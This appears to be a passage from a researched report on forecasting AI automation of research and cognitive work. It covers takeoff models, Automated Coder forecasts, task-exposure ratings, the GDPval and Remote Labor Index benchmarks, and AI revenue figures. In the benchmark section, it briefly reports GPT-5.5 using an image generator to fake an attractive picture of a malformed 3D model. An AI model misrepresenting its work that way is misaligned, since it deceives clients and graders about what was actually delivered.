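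Davidson kept his estimate of less than a year from AGI to AI far beyond human ability, even after allowing for slow experiments and long training runs. AI software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and he expected AGI to increase the labor devoted to improving it more than tenfold, so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less. This estimate depends heavily on how much researchers can do with a fixed number of chips, which the available data can't settle.

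### Thresholds that don't count tasks

Research tasks are hard to list and weigh, so some forecasters ask instead what a company would lose without its staff. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

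Suppose a company would program at half its usual speed without its programmers and at a third of its usual speed without AI. Its AI qualifies as an Automated Coder, even though the programmers still double the company's programming speed. The milestone covers only programming, so the company could still depend on people for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

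A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence proposed that AI R&D is fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. For example, if scores had been rising by 10 points a year, they would have to keep rising by more than 7.5 points a year without the staff.

In one respect, this test is much stricter than requiring AI to do a high share of tasks. To pass, AI must be able to do every essential research task, though it may do some of them worse than people. This is because output in Davidson's production function falls to zero if any essential task goes undone. An AI that could do only 99 percent of the essential tasks would therefore produce nothing without human staff.

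The same forecaster points out that the 25 percent figure is arbitrary. Other cut-offs give very different dates, as three further milestones show.

| Milestone | What would happen without people | Rough forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Research would continue, however slowly | Within about 2 years |
| Parity | Research would slow less than it would without AI | About 4 years |
| Supremacy | Research would speed up | About 5 years |

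The 25 percent test sets a threshold somewhat beyond parity. If the threshold is the point where people are a hindrance, rather than the first sign of independent progress, the forecast moves from about two years to about five, even though the expected pace of AI is the same. Two forecasters who expect "automated research" in two and five years may therefore agree about how AI will progress and differ only in how they define the term.

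These milestones are also hard to observe. No company will dismiss its researchers to test whether AI can continue without them, and when AI first becomes barely adequate, nobody will have a reason to hand the research over to it. The forecaster thought AI was close enough to adequate that it might already have reached that point unnoticed. Farming, by comparison, would still stop entirely without people, despite centuries of improvements in machinery.

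### Forecasting the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project first forecast its milestone from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters choose the time horizon at which AI would qualify as an Automated Coder, and the group's model converts that horizon into the effective compute required. The model then simulates how soon developers could reach that level of compute, accounting for the help they get from AI along the way.

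The right horizon is unclear. The median setting was about 125 years of human work, and no tests exist for tasks that long. It is also unclear whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. Going from a task of 8 hours to one of 125 years, at 2,000 working hours a year, takes about 15 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, this takes five years. If the first takes four months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the last, it takes about two years and eight months, and the horizon would become infinite after three years and four months. One critic noted that changing this assumption alone could move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

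In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the news report *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). They changed their forecasts partly because they switched to a newer version of METR's measurements.

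In August the forecasts became slightly earlier again, and the group added two methods that don't use time horizons. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1. In the simplest version, they assume that this amount doubles at a constant rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

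Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. With these numbers, the formula predicts the Automated Coder in 21 months, around May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption | Months remaining |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| The Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 | 25 |
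| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today is only 1.04 | 44 |

Today's uplift matters more here than the exact threshold, which matters much less than it does with time horizons. The evidence on today's uplift is poor. The lowest value in the table comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The faster doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

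The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters then guess what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. This is the least direct method, because revenue also depends on prices and how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

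All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason to be more confident. The agreement is weak evidence for those dates, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. The group concedes in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced those choices. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift formula before he set his own numbers.

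The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario it had published earlier, and judged that progress was running at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of that speed and in early 2028 at 60 percent. But different measures of progress gave different speeds, so this check also depends on judgment.

The August update clarified that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments. Until then, the forecasters had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for one. A slowdown would therefore mean later dates. The group also changed its model so that companies must train a new system before they can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely in the model.

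The group's nearest equivalent to AGI is a later milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was less than two and a half years away. When a reader noted that his and Lifland's dates had not converged as the milestone approached, Lifland agreed this was somewhat concerning. They have seen the same evidence and use the same model, so their disagreement comes from inputs and adjustments that nobody can yet measure well.

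### A simpler model of 99 percent automation

The critic who noted the range from 2028 to 2049 had built a simpler model, which forecasts when AI will do 99 percent of AI R&D and gives a median date of late 2032. In most of its runs, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, partly because computing power keeps growing.

In this model, automated tasks can't make up for the ones people still do. If AI does a share f of the work, it multiplies research labor by 1/(1 − f), the minimum gain from Davidson's framework. At 99 percent, each researcher gets as much done as 100 would without AI. The share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. It rises slowly at first, fastest around 50 percent, and slowly again as it nears 100 percent, which it never quite reaches.

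On this curve, the odds of automation, f/(1 − f), grow by a constant factor each year if effective compute grows steadily. Suppose AI at the start of 2026 had the same effect as having 1.6 times as many researchers. That corresponds to 37.5 percent automation, or odds of 0.6. If the share was 20 percent a year earlier, the odds were 0.25, so they grew 2.4-fold. At that rate, the odds reach 99, or 99 percent automation, in late 2031. The AI Futures model's median for AI's effect on programming was 1.8, which would move the date to early 2030. A small difference in the estimate of how much AI helps today changes the date by more than a year and a half.

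The full model allows for uncertainty by drawing its inputs at random. The two that matter most are how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how fast the automated share rises as effective compute grows. The others have modest effects. A reader who added tighter bottlenecks found that they delayed the date by perhaps two years, less than he expected, and that the shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power mattered more.

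Nobody has tested the S-shaped curve against much data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The model also leaves out training data and treats programming and research taste as one skill. Another forecaster thought the model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would reach 99 percent before 2040, and the modeler agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's forecast. Jones and Tonetti's growth model implies much slower change, and the modeler attributed his disagreement with them to whether AI R&D is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

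### When progress would sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues define a threshold by its effect on progress rather than by the share of tasks automated. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities would improve faster and faster even without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because progress will still slow down if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Davidson had estimated about a 65 percent chance that, after AGI, software would improve faster and faster for a time on roughly fixed hardware.

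The condition follows one trip around the feedback loop. More research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each step as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if:

(algorithms' response to research) × (capability's response to algorithms) × (research's response to capability) > 1

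They set the first term to 1, because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort had also roughly tripled. They take the second from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. Their figure of 6.5 means a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to continue without weakening, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by about 15 percent.

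The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped programmers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent for each of the 16 points. At that rate, a gain of 7 points would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold, so each round of improvement would be weaker than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, while research also depends on experiments.

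The conclusion could still easily change because the first term is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since AI companies began running large numbers of coding agents, which would raise the threshold. The calculation also leaves out revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and strengthens the loop.

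Cunningham and colleagues qualify the result, saying that the feedback appears to be strengthening. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9 percent is also an average, so it could hide a recent rise. For example, gains of 5 percent a point over the first ten points and 15 percent over the last six would produce almost the same total, but AI would already have reached the threshold. To find out, companies would need to measure how much each new model adds to research, for instance by giving it to some teams before others.

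Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing use to zero would make training twice as efficient, but there would be no further gains until AI could improve the other one.

Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is more likely to begin in work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become very good at improving algorithms while remaining much less useful in jobs where success is harder to define. In that case, AI could pass a high threshold for AI R&D years before it could do all the work in Davidson's economic basket.

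## Task ratings and tests on real work

A forecast of the two milestones must start from an estimate of the share of work that AI can do today. Davidson inferred this share from the size of the AI market. Researchers have since tried more direct methods. They rate tasks by whether AI could do them, or they give AI systems samples of professional work and have people grade the results.

### How ratings become a percentage

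Most rating studies start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 1,016 occupations through 18,796 tasks. People or a language model read each task's description and judge whether AI could do the task or speed it up. The researchers average the ratings within each occupation, then weight the occupations by employment or wages. Economists call the resulting percentage "exposure".

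Many recent estimates build on ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time needed for it by at least half without lowering the quality. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, they estimated that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent at least half.

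Eloundou and colleagues also sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the task AI could complete at high quality. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used these categories to estimate exposure across US jobs. It estimated that AI could do none of the work in 29 percent of jobs and less than half in another 29 percent. AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work in more than a quarter of jobs, but all of it without significant oversight in only about 1 percent. The share of jobs counted as exposed is therefore 42 percent if AI must be able to do at least half of the work, and about 1 percent if it must be able to do all of it.

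Exposure was highest in office and administrative work, at 75.5 percent of tasks, and below 10 percent in construction. It rose with earnings up to about the 80th percentile, where AI could do around half of the work, then fell among the best-paid occupations, such as executives and medical specialists. Overall, 40 percent of US labor income was exposed.

The 40 percent figure depends as much on how the ratings are combined as on the ratings themselves. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu used the same ratings and got half that figure. Arnon shows how different weights for the five categories change the result.

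| Part of the task AI could do | Eloundou's scores | Acemoglu | Arnon's main estimate | Arnon's broader estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 to 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 90 to 99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exposed share of the economy** | **38%** | **20%** | **40%** | **48%** |

Most of the gap between 20 and 40 percent comes from the middle row. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of the task, and left out tasks at or below that level. The category covers tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent, so Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better. But none of these weights can correct a mistaken rating, and the raters judged written descriptions of work without testing AI on it.

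### Weighting tasks by time and place

Davidson's weights depend on how long people spend on each task. O\*NET records how often workers do each task but not how long it takes, so Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks a weight of 0.5.

This can distort the result badly. Under those weights, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimate that these tasks take only 16 percent of the therapist's working time. For a therapist who earns $50,000 a year, weighting tasks by time lowers the exposed pay from $22,000 to $8,000.

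To estimate the missing durations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a language model to pick which of two tasks takes longer each time a worker does it, so the model never had to estimate a number of hours. They then calculated durations that fit these rankings and, combined with how often people do each task, add up to a normal working day. The method assumes that how often a worker does a task is unrelated to how long it takes each time, and the rankings could be wrong in occupations the model has little information about. As a check, the researchers collected data from workers in several occupations.

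Measuring exposure by time instead of by number of tasks lowered it in most occupations but raised it in the most exposed ones. It also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, swapping clerical jobs for analytical ones. Since analytical work usually pays more, weighting by time could raise the exposed share of pay in some parts of the economy even though it lowers exposure in the typical occupation.

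Exposure to automation also varies by country. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model rate 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies, accounting for local conditions such as equipment and digital records. The share of tasks that current technology could feasibly automate, at least in part, ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. These figures include automation by robots and conventional software. AI was central to about 35 percent of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest.

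In low-income countries, 43 percent of all ratings changed from exposed to not exposed when the model rated tasks for local conditions instead of American ones. The local ratings also predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed ratings in 11 of the 12 countries where Garg and colleagues compared the two. Applying American ratings to the whole world therefore exaggerates exposure. The exaggeration would be smaller in Davidson's measure than in a count of tasks or workers, because he weights by pay and low-income countries account for little of the world's pay.

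### From possible to profitable

A rating doesn't show whether using AI would save money. Brookings gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6 percent of their work. A camera system could do this, but it would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost.

"Beyond AI Exposure" identifies 414 tasks that computer vision, AI that interprets images, could take over in some way. It estimates the cost of building systems as accurate as workers said each task required, then compares that cost with wages. About 36 percent of US jobs outside farming included at least one such task, but only 8 percent included one that was worth automating. The tasks worth automating accounted for 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks.

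Acemoglu's framework multiplies exposure by a figure of this kind:

share of the economy affected = share exposed × share of exposed tasks worth automating

With Arnon's inputs, this is 40 percent × 23 percent, or just over 9 percent of GDP. The 20 percent exposure that Arnon attributes to Acemoglu would give 4.6 percent. Even then, AI would help people with most of these tasks rather than do them alone. Arnon assumes that AI saves about 25 percent of the labor cost on these tasks at first and 40 percent in later decades, which is one reason the projected gain in GDP is only 1.5 percent by 2035.

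The 23 percent figure is doubtful for language models because it describes vision systems that each firm pays to customize for its own use. Brookings estimates that if providers sold such systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the share worth automating would rise to as much as 88 percent. Companies already sell language models as a service to many firms at once. Using 88 percent in the formula would raise Arnon's result from about 9 percent of GDP to about 35 percent. The right figure for language models is probably between 23 and 88 percent, because firms still have to connect a general model to their own records and procedures.

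*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of computer vision, found an even smaller share worth automating. In its model, firms choose how accurate to make their systems, not only whether to replace workers. Good accuracy is often cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more, so a firm may let AI handle the easy cases and keep people for the rest. When each firm builds its own system, about 11 percent of the pay for vision work is worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. The share again rises sharply if the whole economy can use one system.

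Li and colleagues argue that partial automation may permanently be the cheapest arrangement, rather than a stage on the way to full automation. This would delay the date when AI does all cognitive work more than the date when it could do all of it. Davidson's milestones include some customization costs, but mostly leave out the cost of running a very accurate system.

### Why 20 percent exposure is not the 20 percent milestone

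In 2023, Davidson put the share of cognitive work that AI could readily automate at less than 1 percent. Ratings published that year imply exposure of 20 to 48 percent, depending on how they are weighted. Exposure measures something different, since otherwise AI would have reached the 20 percent milestone before most firms had tried it.

The main reason for the difference is that a task can be exposed even if a person must still do part of it. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract, the time-saving definition counts the whole task as exposed, though the lawyer still does half as many hours of work on it as before. The automation categories have a similar problem. An O\*NET task contains nearly four smaller activities on average, and Arnon credits AI with 70 percent of a task if it could do between 50 and 90 percent, while Davidson credits AI only with the smaller activities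 it can readily perform. Exposure ratings also don't account for whether there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the work.

Other differences make exposure figures understate the share of cognitive work that AI can automate. The figures usually include pay for manual work in the total, which lowers the percentage, and ratings from 2023 miss much of what newer AI can do. There is no fixed factor for converting exposure into Davidson's task share, so a rise in exposure from 20 to 40 percent doesn't show that the automatable share has doubled.

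### Grading AI against professionals: GDPval

Tests on real work replace the rater's guess with finished work that someone can inspect. The broadest such test of office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Together, people in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

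Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote from a customer's request and a spreadsheet. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and based its main results on those 220.

Expert graders from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and usually spent more than an hour on each comparison. The AI passed if the grader judged its work at least as good as the professional's. Two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, so small differences in score mean little.

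Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest pass rate in the first results, from 2025, at 47.6 percent. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties.

A score of 74 percent doesn't mean AI can do 74 percent of the work in these occupations. The prompt contains all the necessary context, whereas an employee often has to work out what the customer wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the AI systems did worse. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to other people, using a company's own software, or drawing on knowledge that nobody has written down.

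The professionals in the comparison worked without AI, but employers can increasingly hire people who use it. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) reran the 220 public tasks with GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download. The model matched experts who had used AI about half as often as it matched experts who had not. The assisted experts were also about 23 percent faster. Zeinali and colleagues used another AI model as the judge, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked, so the size of the drop in the match rate is uncertain.

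### Whole freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, produces much lower scores. It contains 240 projects, most of them paid jobs that freelancers had already completed through the website Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. They took a person 29 hours on average, although half took less than about 12, and the typical price was $200.

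The AI receives the client's brief and the original files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The AI passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed with each other 94 percent of the time, partly because most of the AI's work was obviously inadequate. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI improves.

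In October 2025, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six of them. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, out of about $144,000 for all the projects, so the result weighted by price was 1.2 percent. Weighting by price is closer to how Davidson counts. Common problems included missing components, corrupted files and poor quality. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

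Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports gave 16.1 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to the model.

Part of the improvement came from better testing conditions. The first AI systems had one hour for each project and little specialized software. In 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts before submission. But the conditions don't explain all of the improvement, because two other models tested with a similar setup in 2026, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored only 8.3 and 6.3 percent. The newer conditions also fit Davidson's definition better, since he allows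 firms a year to prepare.

### Why the scores differ so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly completed freelance projects |
| Typical result | Documents, spreadsheets and presentations | Video, 3D models, designs and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard for passing | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as a freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
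| Best score in the first published results | 47.6% (October 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Best score in later results | 74% (as of February 2026) | 15.8% (as of July 2026) |

The evidence that task length explains the results is weak. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. AI took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but it failed at tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, far below GDPval's. Its developers had made the tasks deliberately hard and filled the AI's workspace with irrelevant files.

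The kind of work probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models handle well. On the Remote Labor Index, AI has to operate design software and notice faults by looking or listening. Fable 5 produced a much better ring design than earlier attempts, but the prongs still looked unprofessional. GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it.

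The choice of tasks also affects the scores. The Remote Labor Index excludes back-end programming, at which AI is relatively strong, because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser. It also excludes projects that need teamwork or conversations with the client, which would probably be difficult for AI. So neither score is an estimate of the share of remote work that AI could automate. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly on such tests to change jobs by letting people delegate more and spend more time checking results. They don't think even top scores would show that AI could replace entire professions.

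The freelance projects also show the risk of using AI as the grader. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it matched human scores for older models. Among newer models, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3 percent. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how much they could do. Catching the fake bathroom picture required opening and inspecting the 3D file, which the AI judge couldn't do for the same reason the AI worker couldn't.

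### Whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps

The time between the 20 and 100 percent milestones depends on whether AI gets better at most tasks together or masters them one group at a time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls steady improvement across many tasks a "rising tide" and a sudden jump in ability on a narrow set of tasks a "crashing wave." It tested AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, and found little evidence of crashing waves.

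On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Success means work of minimally sufficient quality, a lower standard than matching a professional. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if recent trends continue, AI will reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

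The last few percentage points could take longer. Between the two dates, the odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.3. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the success rate would reach about 92 percent at the start of 2030 but wouldn't reach 99 percent until about 2036. The two starting figures are rounded, so the 2036 date could easily be wrong by several years.

The automatable share can grow unevenly even when AI's average success rate improves steadily. Suppose there are ten equally valuable tasks, and firms will automate one only if AI succeeds at it at least 95 percent of the time. If AI succeeds 70 percent of the time on every task, firms will automate none of them. If its success rate on every task then rises steadily to 96 percent, the automatable share jumps from 0 to 100 percent. But if AI always succeeds at seven of the tasks and always fails at the other three, its average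 is also 70 percent, while the automatable share is already 70 percent and the remaining tasks may take much longer to automate.

A rising tide therefore makes a short interval between the milestones more plausible, at least for text-based work, because AI could become reliable enough at many tasks at about the same time. It would also give people more warning, since success rates would visibly rise before AI crossed the threshold. The whole economy could still take longer to automate. Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, while the Remote Labor Index includes many kinds of work that AI still does poorly.

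### Trying to automate one job

A person who knows a job well can test AI on parts of it that don't fit a benchmark. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member describes giving AI agents three real tasks from the organization's work and spending 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt. The agents did none of the tasks well enough for the staff member to use the result.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Writer's date for a 50 percent chance of success |
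|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for the GATE growth model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of feedback | A readable draft with so many errors that starting again seemed easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

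The third task is routine work that takes a person about two hours, yet the agents struggled with menus and copying. They were much better at building the website, which would take a person several days. According to one cited finding, METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen.

This test is small and subjective. The same person chose the tasks, wrote the instructions and judged the results, and deliberately picked work that would be hard for AI. An hour of preparation is also far less than the year that Davidson allows. The test used agents from early 2026. The writer gave AI only a 5 to 10 percent chance of succeeding at each task by the end of that year, so these forecasts will soon be easy to check.

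The writer doesn't expect to lose the job when AI can do all three tasks, because people will move to the work AI still does badly. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions before they record a podcast. If AI wrote better questions, the staff would still need to understand them well enough to ask good follow-ups. Such tasks are hard to list in advance, and the writer thinks forecasts based on a short description of a job will usually predict its automation too early. The writer expects AI to become able to do large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029, and the rest several years later.

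## Records of use in the economy and inside AI companies

Sales and usage records show what people already use AI to do, whereas ratings and tests estimate what it could do. The records set a rough lower limit on AI's ability, because AI can do a task if firms have given it that task and the work is satisfactory. Records from AI companies should give a limit closer to AI's real ability than records from the rest of the economy, because AI companies adopt their own systems quickly.

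### The revenue yardstick

Davidson compared the AI market with the value of cognitive work, valuing each 1 percent of that work at about $0.5 trillion a year. Newer revenue figures allow the same comparison for late 2026.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Four such quarters would bring the two companies $108 billion together. Slightly more recent figures are available for annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* estimates that Anthropic's had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

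| Basis | Yearly amount | Share of cognitive work, at $0.5 trillion for each 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of the AI market that Davidson used in 2023 | $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | $108 billion | 0.22% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, latest annualized revenue | $130 billion | 0.26% |
| The 20 percent milestone | $10 trillion | 20% |

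The 2026 percentages are calculated from unaudited figures, which can be badly wrong, and OpenAI's figures come from unnamed sources. In September, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in *Scoop*. OpenAI told investors the same month that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The article also reports that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, so adding the two companies' revenue mixes two methods.

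These errors make little difference, since the disputed $20 billion changes the share by only 0.04 percentage points. Davidson's figure for world GDP is also out of date. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $118 trillion for 2025. If workers still receive half of that, 1 percent of their pay is $590 billion, and the latest share falls from 0.26 to 0.22 percent. The total leaves out Google, Microsoft and every other seller of AI, but they would have to earn $370 billion a year from AI to bring the share up to 1 percent.

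A low share is weak evidence of how far away the milestones are if revenue is growing fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. Four more years of tripling would raise it from $130 billion to $10.5 trillion, slightly more than Davidson's value for 20 percent automation. In the default run of the Full Takeoff Model, AI doesn't automate 1 percent of cognitive tasks until about 2029, so a reading of a quarter of a percent in 2026 doesn't mean AI is behind the model's schedule.

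Four more years of tripling is a lot to assume, though. OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed in October and November. Hindustan Times reports that the November figure was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, largely because customers were unimpressed by its GPT-6.2 model. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent, which would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year if it lasted.

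### Work that revenue misses, and revenue without automation

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, while the task share counts what people used to earn for the same work. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a year for bookkeeping and then buys AI that does all of it for $5,000. The AI company's revenue rises by $5,000, but the task share counts the automated work at $50,000. Davidson allows for this in a footnote, noting that AI may add more to GDP than the size of its market.

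For AI to be doing 1 percent of cognitive work already, each dollar of the $130 billion in revenue would have to replace about $4 in wages, which is believable. At 20 percent, each dollar would have to replace about $77. The tightest spending limit in Redwood Research's comparison of AI and human costs was one thirty-second of the human cost. At that ratio, each dollar of revenue would replace $32 in wages, and AI's share would be only about 8 percent. Paid use of these two companies' systems is therefore very unlikely to have reached 20 percent of cognitive work, even if AI could do that much with full adoption.

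Falling prices make revenue a less reliable measure of how much work is automated. In October, OpenAI introduced a model for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A customer who switched from one of those two models to the cheaper one would pay OpenAI half as much to process the same invoices.

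Much AI use brings in no subscription revenue. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, and more than a billion use it for free. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that the benefit to consumers is substantially larger than the companies' revenue. But much of that benefit comes from private use, which Davidson's measure does not count.

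Private use is also one reason revenue can overstate automation. A subscription costs the same whether the customer uses it to draft contracts or to plan a holiday. Advertising in ChatGPT had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue by early December, but advertisers pay for users' attention rather than for work. Anthropic's revenue probably tracks paid work more closely, because most of it comes from businesses that pay for each use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. But Anthropic charges by the amount of text its models process, so a firm pays for failed drafts as well as finished ones, and it pays the same when an employee has to redo half the work.

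Current prices may not last either. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. Part of the loss comes from developing future models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on each customer. But a task counts in Davidson's measure only if automating it is profitable, and some tasks may be profitable to automate only while investors cover part of the cost.

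### How people use AI at work

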